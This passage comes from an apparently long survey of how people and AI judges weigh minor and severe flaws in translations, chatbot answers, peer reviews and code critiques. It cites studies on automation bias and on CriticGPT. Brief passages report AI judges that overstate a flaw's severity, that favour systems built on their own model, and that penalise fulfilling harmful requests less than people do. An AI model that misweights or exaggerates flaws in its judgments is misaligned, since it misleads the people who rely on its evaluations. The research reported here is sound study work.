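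The translators didn't copy the tutorial's scores exactly, though. As an attention check, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, and the average score fell from 79.5 to 52.6. The inserted error lowered scores by about 27 points rather than 80, partly because some translators overlooked it. The translators might still have kept the tutorial's ratio while using milder penalties. To find out, researchers could train one group with a ratio of 2 and another with a ratio of 10, then compare the fitted weights.

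### Why translators' own scores did better than totals

If raters only added up points in their heads, a formula could do it more reliably. Kocmi and colleagues compared raters' own scores and a formula's scores with an expert benchmark, the MQM annotations from the research competition. They measured how closely each method's ordering of the translations matched the benchmark's, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

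| Group | Translators' own scores | Point totals from their marks |
|---|---|---|
| First, bilingual speakers | 0.227 | 0.170 |
| Second, translators | 0.250 | 0.236 |

The translators' own scores came closer to the benchmark in both groups, even though the benchmark consists of point totals. All four figures are low, however, and the advantage in the second group is small. Ratings from people who had marked no errors reached 0.209, so marking errors first may improve a score only slightly.

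One reason for the difference is that raters can lower a score without marking an error, while point totals count only marked errors. In the attention checks, raters marked the random words in 56% of cases but scored the spoiled version lower in 86%. The tutorial also told them to give a clumsy sentence about 70% without marking an error in it.

A person can also avoid counting one mistake twice. In one example, a translator marked a single wrong German verb in two places, because the auxiliary verb was also wrong, and gave the sentence 70%. A formula would have deducted points for both marks.

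### Choices between chatbot answers

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied about 5,200 comparisons, excluding ties, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI models and pick the better answer. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, labelled the minor, moderate and severe errors in each answer. The study also covered 26 other properties, such as clarity and friendliness. GPT-4-Turbo rated all of these except length, which the team measured by counting words.

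The researchers then fitted logistic regressions to the choices. The table shows the estimated chance that a judge prefers the answer with fewer errors of a given severity when the two answers are otherwise equal. We calculated the log-odds from these averages.

| The answer has fewer | People | Log-odds | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| severe errors | 62.9% | 0.53 | 76.2% | 1.16 |
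| moderate errors | 52.5% | 0.10 | 58.0% | 0.32 |
| minor errors | 49.0% | −0.04 | 50.1% | 0.00 |

People gave severe errors about five times the weight of moderate ones. GPT-4-Turbo gave both more weight than people did, but its ratio was lower, at about 3.6. Minor errors had almost no weight for either, so the ratio of severe to minor errors isn't meaningful, because dividing by a number so close to zero can give almost any result.

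With these weights, A has about a 64% chance of winning if B's flaw counts as severe, because A has fewer severe errors and the minor ones hardly matter. If the flaw counts as moderate, A's chance is about 53%. The ESA weights rank B first. This reversal is consistent with the prominence effect, but the two studies also differ in their tasks, raters and ways of counting errors.

Li and colleagues recorded only which answer had fewer errors of each severity, not how many fewer. Answer A would have the same 64% chance whether it had one minor flaw or eighty. The results therefore can't show how many minor errors outweigh a severe one, or whether any number would. The researchers also began the regression with the assumption that most weights are close to zero, which protects against chance patterns but may have hidden a small effect of minor errors.

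C's chance against D is 49% when compared this way, since its only advantage is fewer minor flaws. That is slightly in the direction of dilution, but much too close to 50% to be evidence for it.

Another difficulty is that GPT-4-Turbo both labelled the errors and acted as one of the judges, so an error it missed was absent from its labels and could not influence its choices. This makes its choices easier to predict from its labels than people's choices are. Four of the researchers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 85.1% of the reported errors, so many of the labels could be wrong.

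The people on Chatbot Arena also had no list of errors, so their 62.9% combines how often they noticed a severe error with how much they minded it. For factual questions, they most valued the absence of severe errors, but for advice they most valued rich information, followed by length and good formatting.

### Refusals and factual errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers read 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, and answered yes or no for each of ten kinds of error. A separate group gave the same texts overall scores from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important.

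Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's material lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, got no weight.

That last result is weak evidence of how raters treat harm. Hosking and colleagues used lasso, a type of regression that sets weak effects to zero, and the four kinds of error that received no weight were also the rarest. Harmful content appeared in only about 0.3% of the texts. With the usual form of lasso and the settings they report, an error that rare would have to lower the rating by about 3 points on the five-point scale to receive any weight. Critical flaws are often rare in real work, so a regression can easily miss their effect on ratings.

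Factual errors appeared in about 6% of the texts and refusals in only about 2%, so rarity doesn't explain the low weight of factual errors. People probably overlooked them, because checking a fact takes work, whereas anyone can see that a chatbot has refused to answer. In a second experiment, the researchers checked some of the answers themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'.

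| Tone the AI was told to use | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Confident and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The weights from the first experiment therefore don't show that people, on reflection, consider factual errors unimportant.

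A critique should help raters account for errors they might otherwise miss. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence for this. The overall scores from crowdworkers who had gone through the error checklist correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the other group's scores did. The researchers conclude that the checklist primed people to take those errors into account. However, the same people in this group supplied both the error labels and the scores, which can also produce a correlation.

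### When a bad impression produces the error labels

Regression treats the flaws as causes and the overall judgment as their result. But a person's general impression of something can also affect how they judge its separate qualities, which is called the halo effect. Someone who already dislikes an answer may find more errors in it, or call the same error major instead of minor.

Hosking and colleagues found signs of this in an attention check that showed some answers next to the wrong request. For example, an accurate summary of one article might appear under another article. The mismatch makes an answer irrelevant but doesn't add factual errors or self-contradictions. The instructions told crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced answers. They did not report more repetition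 or refusals, which are easier to recognise.

The ESA estimate may have the same problem. If a translator called an error major because they disliked the sentence, that dislike caused both the severe label and the low score, and part of the 4.8 is circular. A rater who receives a finished critique can't introduce this circularity because the reviewer has already chosen the labels, though the reviewer's general impression may have influenced that choice.

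AI judges show the halo effect too. Sunkavalli examined the separate marks that twelve models gave Brazilian essays for five aspects of writing, and measured how much the marks moved together for reasons other than essay quality. Asking for each mark in a separate request halved this effect. The models were less prone to it than trained people when both used the same marking scheme, although an initial comparison had suggested they were at least as prone. A developer who uses a model to label flaws could likewise submit each flaw in a separate request, although the model would then have less information about how the flaws interact.

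Experimenters can avoid the problem by planting the flaws themselves. Sun and colleagues changed one character in each picture description, so they knew what was wrong with it, and the students' impressions could not have created the error. Because each description contained only one mistake, the results show which kinds of error people take more seriously, but not how people combine several errors into one score.

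### Raters who do not add

The regressions described so far also assume that a flaw has the same effect on the overall judgment whatever else is wrong with the work. A rater who uses a veto rule violates this assumption, which can make the fitted weights misleading.

Suppose a rater accepts a program only if it is both secure and correct. Of 60 programs, 10 are both, 40 are secure but incorrect, and 10 are correct but insecure. The rater gives 1 to the 10 good programs and 0 to the rest. If we fit a weighted sum of security and correctness to these scores, with no constant term, security gets a weight of 0.11 and correctness a weight of 0.44. The rater treats the two requirements alike, and correctness gets four times the weight only because the sample has more programs that are secure but incorrect than programs that are correct but insecure.

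Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that a linear fit can fail in this way and can even reverse the order of importance. They also prove that adding terms doesn't always solve the problem, because some preferences are so far from linear that even a weighted sum with curves and interactions between criteria makes errors of the same order as guessing.

Their alternative assumes only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score. It looks for the rule f that makes this quantity as small as possible:

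average of (f(x) − y)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))²

Here x is a set of ratings on separate criteria, y is the rater's overall score, and g is a weighted sum fitted at the same time as the rule. The first part measures how badly the rule predicts the scores, and the second measures how far it departs from the weighted sum. λ sets how much that departure counts. At λ = 0, the rule can be any function that never decreases as a rating improves, while an infinite λ forces it to be a weighted sum. The researchers fit the rule to three-quarters of the data with many values of λ and keep the value whose rule best predicts the remaining quarter.

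One study applied its method to 332,349 hotel ratings from 2019, in which guests had rated six aspects of their stay, such as service and cleanliness, and then the stay as a whole. A bad aspect lowered the overall rating more than an excellent one raised it. Raising one aspect from one star to two made a large difference to the overall rating when the others had three stars, while raising it from four to five made almost none.

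The new method predicted overall ratings with only 11.6% less error than linear regression, because most of the error came from disagreement among guests. But it removed 69% of the error that a better rule could remove. A weighted sum may therefore predict scores almost as well as a more accurate rule while misrepresenting how people reach them.

Kitch and Shah also analysed 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. Reviewers rated each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4 and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. Contribution accounted for 47% of what the three ratings could predict about the overall score. Raising one rating by a point added about 0.4 to the overall score when the other two were 1 or 2, but about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. The fully linear rule, which keeps the weights fixed, predicted new reviews worst of all the settings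 they tried.

This pattern lies between a weighted sum and a maximum rule. Another weakness lowers the overall score less when a paper is already weak, but it still lowers it. If the same held for critiques, the six nits in D, which has a security hole, would lower the score less than six nits in otherwise sound code. However, the reviewers chose all the ratings themselves, so the halo effect may have contributed to the pattern.

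The method can't detect dilution, because it rules dilution out in advance. If raters really scored D above C, the fitted rule would have to give both the same score. To look for dilution, researchers could add another term to the ordinary regression:

Score = b₀ − b₁ × (minor flaws) − b₂ × (major flaws) + b₃ × (minor flaws) × (major flaws) + e

A positive b₃ means that a minor flaw lowers the score less when the work also has a major one. If b₃ is larger than b₁, adding a minor flaw to work with one major flaw raises the score, an effect called dilution. The single ratio that Kocmi and colleagues report can't show either effect because it comes from a formula without the b₃ term.

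Any rule fitted to a whole group also hides differences among its members. Kitch and Shah cite interviews in which 20 people explained who should have priority for a donated kidney, and half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. If some people add up the factors and others apply a veto, an average of their rules may not describe any of them. The researchers estimate that nearly 16% of decisions at ICLR would change if every reviewer combined the three ratings in the same way, although the estimate relies on a simplified model of how the conference accepts papers.

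### Weaknesses listed in peer reviews

Scientific reviews are closer to critiques than star ratings are, because reviewers write out the weaknesses they find. The number of weaknesses is a poor guide to whether a paper is accepted. *PRAIB* (2026) split 804 human reviews from machine-learning conferences into separate points. Rejected papers averaged 5.93 weaknesses per review and accepted ones 5.24, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of 4.40 across reviews. Some reviews listed none and one listed forty. Part of the variation reflects how finely reviewers divide their criticism, and a simple tally counts a missing citation the same as a fatal error in a proof.

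The type of weakness is more informative. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) used ridge regression, which shrinks uncertain weights without setting them to zero, to predict overall scores from reviewers' comments on different aspects of a paper. Policy concerns were rare but could lower the expected score substantially. Lasso might have given such rare concerns no weight, as it did with harmful content.

According to the same analysis, reviewers who don't mention a paper's significance aren't necessarily criticizing it. Fewer than half of the reviews discussed significance, and those that described the paper's impact tended to have higher scores. High scores were also easier to predict than low ones. This may be because good papers have similar strengths, while a single serious problem of almost any kind can lead to a low score, but a regression on broad categories can't confirm that.

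*DIAGPaper* (2026) estimates severity without using scores at all. At many conferences, a senior reviewer reads the individual reviews and writes a meta-review, which summarises the points that matter for the decision. The impact of a type of weakness is then

Impact = how often meta-reviews mention it ÷ how often individual reviews mention it

The impact of a type of weakness is the share of meta-reviews that mention it divided by the share of reviews that do. If 40% of reviews complain about unclear writing but only 10% of meta-reviews do, its impact is 0.25. If 20% of both mention missing experiments, their impact is 1. This measure is sensible because a minor complaint is unlikely to be repeated in the meta-review. But every weakness of the same type gets the same impact, so an awkward sentence counts as much as an unreadable page. Senior reviewers may also repeat a point because several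 people raised it rather than because it is severe.

Reviewers also influence one another's scores. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared scores before and after authors replied to their reviews, using more than 70,000 records from two years. About three-quarters of the 2025 scores stayed the same. The best predictors of score changes were the reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores, and disagreement fell by 9% to 10% overall. Someone who regresses final scores on a reviewer's listed weaknesses will therefore attribute some of this influence to the weaknesses. Scores from before the discussion are better evidence of how a reviewer weighed the weaknesses.

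### How AI judges weigh flaws

GPT-4-Turbo reacted more strongly to severe errors than any of the 31 other models Li and colleagues tested, all from 2023. The highest figure for severe errors among those models was 65.3%, close to the 62.9% for people, so GPT-4-Turbo's result doesn't show that AI judges in general are stricter than people. Li and colleagues also found that models of similar size had similar preferences, and that training a model to be helpful and harmless usually changed its preferences very little.

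In the picture-description experiment, the text-only model DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human scores overall. When people saw a correct description for comparison, they scored descriptions with the wrong gender about 34 points lower than those with the wrong clothing type. The gap was 24 points for both DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so R1's reasoning before it answers did not bring it closer to the human gap. Both models also penalised a wrong colour about as lightly as a wrong age.

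Kitch and Shah compared AI and human reviewers by fitting a separate rule to each. They used roughly 27,800 reviews from each of three sources, all of the same ICLR 2024 papers.

| Reviewer | Inconsistency | Distance from the human rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.251 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.971 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.139 | 5.157 |

Inconsistency is the average squared error that remains after fitting the best rule. GPT-4o combined its ratings much more consistently than people did. This is unsurprising, because one model wrote all its reviews and thousands of people wrote the others. But Llama was almost as inconsistent as the whole human group. A consistent judge can still weigh flaws differently from people. The distances between each model's rule and the human rule are also squared, so GPT-4o's rule typically differed from the human one by about 1 point on a ten-point scale, and Llama's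 by about 2.3.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had three more recent models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, choose between answers in 27,734 pairs for which human choices were also available. They used software to find 32 recurring differences between answers, rather than naming the properties in advance, and another model described each one. Eighteen of the descriptions passed a test of accuracy.

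The models differed most clearly from people on refusals, which had lowered human scores most in Hosking's study. One of the 18 differences was whether an answer fulfilled a harmful or inappropriate request or refused it. Fulfilling the request raised an answer's chances of being chosen by about six percentage points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude as judges than with people. A refusal that many users would call a serious failure may therefore count as a small flaw, or no flaw, with these judges.

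Simple combinations of the 32 differences predicted the models' choices only moderately well, scoring 0.61 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features from a neural network trained to predict the choices scored 0.81 to 0.84. Wedgwood and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges don't simply add up advantages and disadvantages. However, the network also had information about the request, which the simpler method lacked, so the gap may partly reflect that extra information.

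The researchers removed requests with an objectively correct answer because they expected correctness to decide most of those choices. This assumes that a wrong answer is almost always rejected, which the study doesn't test. Its weights describe how the three models choose when neither answer is plainly wrong, so they don't measure how much more a critical error counts than a minor one.

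## What happens when an AI supplies the severity labels

Raters increasingly start from flaws that an AI model has already found and labelled by severity. This can change their judgment by alerting them to flaws they would have missed, and the labels can also change how seriously they take flaws they would have noticed anyway.

### Translators correct the AI's marks

In the AI-assisted version of ESA that Zouhar and colleagues tested, the AI's marks came from GEMBA, a set of instructions that makes the language model GPT-4 list a translation's errors and label each one minor or major. The translator can click on a highlighted error to change its severity or remove it, and can mark errors the AI missed. The translator then sets a score, with no suggestion from the AI, on a slider from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar).

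GEMBA tends to mark too many errors rather than too few, which suits this arrangement because a translator can delete a false mark faster than find a missed error. But GEMBA's instructions define a major error as one that disrupts the flow and makes the text difficult or impossible to understand, while the translators' guidelines also include errors that seriously change the meaning. A wrong number in a smooth sentence could therefore count as minor for the AI and major for the translator.

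Twenty-one professional translators rated 13 German versions of 207 short English passages. The table compares their results with those of unassisted ESA. The errors and penalty points per passage are calculated from the published averages using the usual weights of 1 and 5.

| Average per passage | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Minor errors | 0.28 | 0.88 |
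| Major errors | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Penalty points | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Translators' own score | 81.8 | 76.7 |

With AI marks, the penalty rose about fourfold, but the translators' own scores fell by only 5 points. Without AI marks, translations lost 18.2 score points for 1.1 penalty points. If each penalty point had kept lowering the score by that much, the average score with AI marks would have been about 25.

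### Why the scores barely moved

The labels don't support the idea that the AI added mostly small errors, because major errors rose 4.5-fold and minor ones 3.1-fold. The translators evidently didn't think the AI systematically labelled small errors as major, since changes of severity made up 12.0% of their edits and 60% of those changes raised the severity.

Another possibility is saturation, meaning that each further error lowers the score less than the one before. But average scores were far above the minimum of 0, and the AI's marks weren't concentrated in a few terrible passages. The AI marked at most one error in 62% of passages and at most two in 81%, so saturation would have to begin at about the second error.

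The translators may also have discounted the AI's marks. A translator who half agrees with a mark can leave it in place and ignore it when choosing the score. Deleting it takes an extra click, and keeping it has no consequence for them.

The unassisted translators had probably also lowered their scores for errors they never marked, as they often did with the random words in the attention checks. The AI-assisted group took the same test, and the AI's marks did not include the random words.

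| Attention check | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the random words | 56% | 71% |
| Gave the spoiled version a lower score | 86% | 76% |
| Average number of errors marked in the spoiled version | 1.86 | 4.48 |
| Average score for the spoiled version | 52.6 | 52.6 |

Both groups gave the spoiled translations the same average score, although one group's error lists were more than twice as long. This suggests that the AI affected which errors translators listed more than their opinion of the text. The matching scores don't show whether translators had already taken the additional errors into account or didn't think they were real errors. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the 5-point fall in ordinary scores to priming, since the highlights draw attention to a translation's errors.

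The fourfold rise also depends on how many errors raters mark by themselves, since AI marks lengthen the list most when raters would otherwise mark few. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave AI marks to 18 professionals who regularly use MQM. Without help, these raters marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems did. When they started from the AI's marks, they deleted at least a quarter of them but added enough to end up with roughly 2.5 to 2.8 errors for every AI mark, about as many as without help.

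### Higher agreement and better judgment

Translators agree more when they start from the same marks. The table shows how strongly two sets of ratings of the same passages correlated in the ESA experiment.

| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Two translators, own scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Two translators, penalty totals | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Same translator two months later, own scores | 0.222 | 0.486 |
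| Same translator two months later, penalty totals | 0.282 | 0.689 |

Agreement on penalty totals had to rise, because both translators received the same AI list and kept most of it. Agreement on the scores is more informative, since the AI didn't supply those. But a misleading highlight can push both translators toward the same score, so Zouhar and colleagues compared the scores with separate MQM annotations of the same translations. The correlation was 0.292 with AI marks and about 0.24 without them. Accuracy seems to have improved, but less than agreement did.

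However, this improvement could hide a bias that the AI-assisted translators share with GEMBA. Both ranked a translation system built on GPT-4, the model GEMBA uses, as the best. The researchers warn that the method favours systems built on the same model and suggest using two different models to produce the marks.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks. Those who saw a model's suggested labels often adopted them, which moved the overall mix of labels towards the model's. They weren't faster, but they felt more confident. The model then looked more accurate when the researchers tested it against these labels, partly because its own suggestions had shaped them. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

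*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small case of the same narrowing of opinion, this time with a full critique. The original reviewers of a conference paper had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who worked from one shared AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. With a single paper, chance could easily explain the difference, but a developer who saw only the second set of scores would think the paper was easy to judge. The AI also inferred scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from the four human critiques, including a 6 for the reviewer who had given the paper a 3.

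Riley and colleagues had a better test of whether AI marks improve accuracy. They compared raters' marks with annotations that one person had made and the same person or another had later revised, all without AI. In nearly every comparison, raters who started from AI marks agreed with these annotations more than raters who started from nothing. Shared AI influence can't explain that result, because the people who produced the annotations hadn't seen the AI's marks.

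### Whether raters correct wrong marks

Editing AI marks works only if raters remove the false ones. To check whether they do, Riley and colleagues picked random spans of one or two words in which none of three earlier raters had seen an error, labelled them major errors, and mixed these false marks with a human rater's real ones. Raters didn't know where any of the marks came from.

| What raters did with the false major errors | Chinese to English | English to German |
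|---|---|---|
| Deleted them | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed them | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Kept them as they were | 12.8% | 24.8% |

The researchers had expected almost no one to keep these marks. A few raters account for much of the problem. One kept 78.8% of the marks, while the median rater kept 8.8% in Chinese to English and 13.5% in English to German. Under MQM, each false major error that a rater keeps adds a 5-point penalty to the translation's score.

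Translators become more sceptical after they catch the AI in an obvious mistake. In the ESA experiment, they accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before an attention check and 73% in the document just after it. In the attention check, the AI had left a piece of nonsense unmarked, which is a good reason to search for other missed errors but a weaker reason to doubt the errors it did mark.

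An AI's minor labels probably need the most correction. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared the marks of four models with those of professional translators, counting a match when two marks overlapped and had the same severity. For major errors, the F1 between models and people was 0.31 to 0.43, close to the 0.45 between two people. For minor errors it was only 0.12 to 0.17, against 0.33 between people. None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, so newer ones may do better. With models like these, the eight nits listed for answer A would be much less trustworthy than the single major flaw reported for B.

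Raters may not notice how error highlights affect them. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations, and three-quarters of the translators saw highlights for minor and major errors. In one version, a "major" highlight meant that three earlier translators had all changed the words and a "minor" one that two of the three had, so the label measured agreement rather than harm. The researchers also planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed statements and wrong numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors, yet most said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors.

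Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text when they had highlights, while translators into Dutch changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part. But only three translators per language worked without highlights, so the habits of one or two people could have produced much of the difference.

### The same case with a different label

The clearest way to test a label's effect is to change only the label and keep the flaw the same. One group of raters could see C's missing check marked "critical" while another saw the same comment marked "minor". Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) describe a close equivalent from medicine in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. With the help of an AI model, they wrote two versions of each of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Both versions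 described the same patient and findings, but one gave an AI estimate of cancer risk that fitted the case and the other gave an estimate that contradicted it by 33 to 80 percentage points. A short AI interpretation accompanied each estimate.

Twenty trainee radiologists each saw one version of every case and decided what to do next, such as ordering a biopsy or returning the patient to annual screening. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

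| Trainees | Estimate fitted the case | Estimate contradicted the case |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The wrong estimate strongly affected the junior trainees but hardly affected the others. For cancers that the AI called low-risk, the junior trainees' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, though each figure comes from only 25 decisions. Senior trainees also recognised the bad estimates. Their median confidence in the AI dropped from 5 out of 5 to 1, while the junior trainees' dropped only from 4 to 3. Every case included an estimate, so the gap between the columns combines the help from a correct estimate with the harm from a wrong one.

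Experience gave less protection in an earlier experiment with real images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the findings look. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
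|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The particular mammograms paired with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. Even so, the fall of more than 35 points among very experienced radiologists is much larger than any among the senior trainees. The trainees read written findings, in which the image had already been interpreted, whereas the radiologists had to interpret it themselves. Seeing 10 correct suggestions in a row may also have made the system seem reliable.

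A comment in a critique resembles the written findings more than the mammogram. If it explains that a file name beginning with `../` opens another user's folder, an experienced programmer can see that "minor" is the wrong label. The label is much harder to check if the comment only says "path handling could be stricter". In both medical experiments, participants also judged the whole case, and the AI's suggestion covered the whole case. A severity label covers only one flaw, so raters still have to decide how to combine it with the others.

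### Labels that the rater can't check

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested severity labels on 73 people who knew little or no Spanish and so had little chance of checking the labels. Participants read English health guidance about COVID-19 with a Spanish machine translation, and decided whether the translation was safe to share with a neighbour. They then saw one of four kinds of AI feedback and decided again. Half of the 20 translations were safe.

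One group saw the suspect words coloured by whether the AI rated the error minor, major or critical. Another read a short assessment of the translation. A third saw the Spanish translated back into English, and the last saw a table of questions with answers drawn from the original and from the back-translation. Every kind of feedback except the coloured highlights significantly improved decisions. Each group had only about 18 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit from the highlights.

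A participant who sees a Spanish word marked "critical" learns that something may be badly wrong, but not what. The question table lets them compare, for example, two different answers about a dose and judge the consequences. Ki and colleagues found that highlights and written assessments, which give a verdict on the translation, led more people to abandon a correct decision than the other two kinds of feedback did. A rater who can't read the code will probably find a comment that shows what the flaw does more useful than the severity label beside it.

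### Drug alerts sorted by severity

Hospitals have used severity labels on a much larger scale. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact dangerously with another, the ordering software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two American teaching hospitals. Both used the same service to detect interactions, but only one displayed the alerts differently by severity.

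| Alerts that doctors complied with | Sorted by severity | Not sorted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The hospital that sorted its alerts by severity also used hard stops for the most severe ones. A hard stop blocks the order, so the 100% figure doesn't measure how persuasive the label was. The figures for moderately severe alerts are better evidence for sorting, but Paterno and colleagues compared existing records from two hospitals, whose doctors and patients may have differed in other ways.

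In the last column, where alerts were not sorted, doctors complied with the most severe alerts more than three times as often as with moderately severe ones. They could evidently distinguish many of these alerts by their content, so the label added to a distinction they already made.

Severity labels on their own can fail to change clinicians' decisions. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* counted 38,409 "very severe" alerts over two years at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, and doctors overrode 88.2% of them. One combination, of two kinds of blood thinner, produced 44% of the alerts, and doctors overrode 92.4% of those. The software assigns the label to a pair of drugs, but the combination may be acceptable for the particular patient the doctor is treating. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes another study, of electronic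 prescribing, in which clinicians accepted high-severity alerts only slightly more often than others.

Ignoring one of these alerts lets a doctor finish an order sooner, whereas a rater gains little by ignoring a flaw labeled "critical". But raters who repeatedly see that label on flaws that turn out to be harmless may learn to discount it in the same way.

### How CriticGPT trades missed bugs for quibbles

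CriticGPT doesn't attach severity labels. Its critiques quote parts of an answer and comment on each, so a rater has only the wording to judge how much a flaw matters. McAleese and colleagues instead had contractors assess severity indirectly, through a form about each critique. They compared four critiques of the same program and answered every question on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question about the critique | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
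|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missed some | Mentioned all |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it relative to the others? | Worst | Best |

The form doesn't record the number of nitpicks, so a critique with one and a critique with six can get the same answer. The instruction to favour critiques without nitpicks left contractors to decide how many nitpicks were worth accepting to catch one more real bug. CriticGPT's reward model was trained on their answers to the last question.

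The choice matters because the more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and also a nitpick or a fake problem. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search. The critic wrote four openings, each commenting on one part of the answer. The reward model picked the best two, and the critic extended each of them in four different ways. After three rounds of extensions there were 28 critiques, and the search chose the one with the highest value of

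Reward model's score + k × (number of quoted parts with comments)

A higher k favours longer critiques. If k is 0.5, two additional comments add 1 point, so the longer critique is chosen unless the reward model scores it more than 1 point lower. The middle setting produced four comments on average. Contractors could also improve the trade-off by editing a finished critique. They often deleted the AI's comments and less often added their own, and the edited critiques had fewer nitpicks and fake problems than CriticGPT's.

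The researchers don't know which setting of k helps raters judge answers best. Finding out would require collecting separate training data with critiques of each length, which they considered too expensive. A low k could hide a critical flaw from the rater, while a high k produces lists like D's, where small complaints surround the security hole and could lead the rater to give it less weight.

The contractors' ratings are also a weak basis for the choice. The contractors agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When they compared two critiques of a real answer without a known bug, they often disagreed about which was better. Critics trained only on unmodified code performed much worse, and the researchers suspect this disagreement was the reason.

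### What the critiques did to ratings

Contractors who read a critique substantially lowered the rating of 24% of supposedly flawless answers, compared with 6% for second contractors who did not read one. But the critic had selected the answers behind the 24%, and that selection alone could account for the difference. Suppose the critic raised problems in a quarter of all the answers, including every answer that a second contractor would have marked down anyway. That contractor would then have marked down 6% ÷ 25%, or 24%, of the selected answers without reading a critique.

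So selection could explain the whole gap only if the critic raised problems in few answers and agreed perfectly with the second contractors. If it raised problems in half the answers, selection could explain at most 12%, and the critiques would have to explain the rest.

The 24% also depends on the contractors' opinion of the problem, which the critique may have influenced. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT sometimes overstates the severity of a problem. In the "/safedir" example, it warns that opening files as read-only could create "unintended vulnerabilities", although the request never mentioned writing to files. A rater who trusts that wording would count this as a second security flaw, though an experienced programmer would consider it a nit at most.

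## Nits, blocking comments and approval in code review

A programmer who wants to alter a shared program usually submits the new code as a proposed change, which GitHub calls a pull request. Colleagues, and increasingly AI models, read and comment on the changed lines. The programmer, called the author, revises the code or replies, sometimes over several rounds. Eventually the reviewers approve the change and the author merges it into the program, or they hold it back.

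The overall judgment in code review is whether to approve the change. It applies only to the current version, so an author whose change isn't approved can fix the flaw and request another review.

### Labels and votes

Google's *How to write code review comments* suggests three labels for comments that don't have to hold up a change. "Nit" marks a minor thing that the author should technically do but that won't matter much. "Optional" marks an idea that may be good but isn't required, and "FYI" marks something to think about for the future. Google warns that authors may treat every comment as mandatory if comments aren't labeled.

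Google's internal review tool also records a status for each comment. As Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs explain in *Critique*, comments are "unresolved" by default, so the author has to deal with them, but a reviewer can post an optional comment as already resolved. The author can merge the change once a reviewer has marked it LGTM ("looks good to me"), the gatekeepers for that code have approved it, and every comment is resolved. Google dropped an earlier rating called "Needs More Work", so reviewers who object must now point to something specific.

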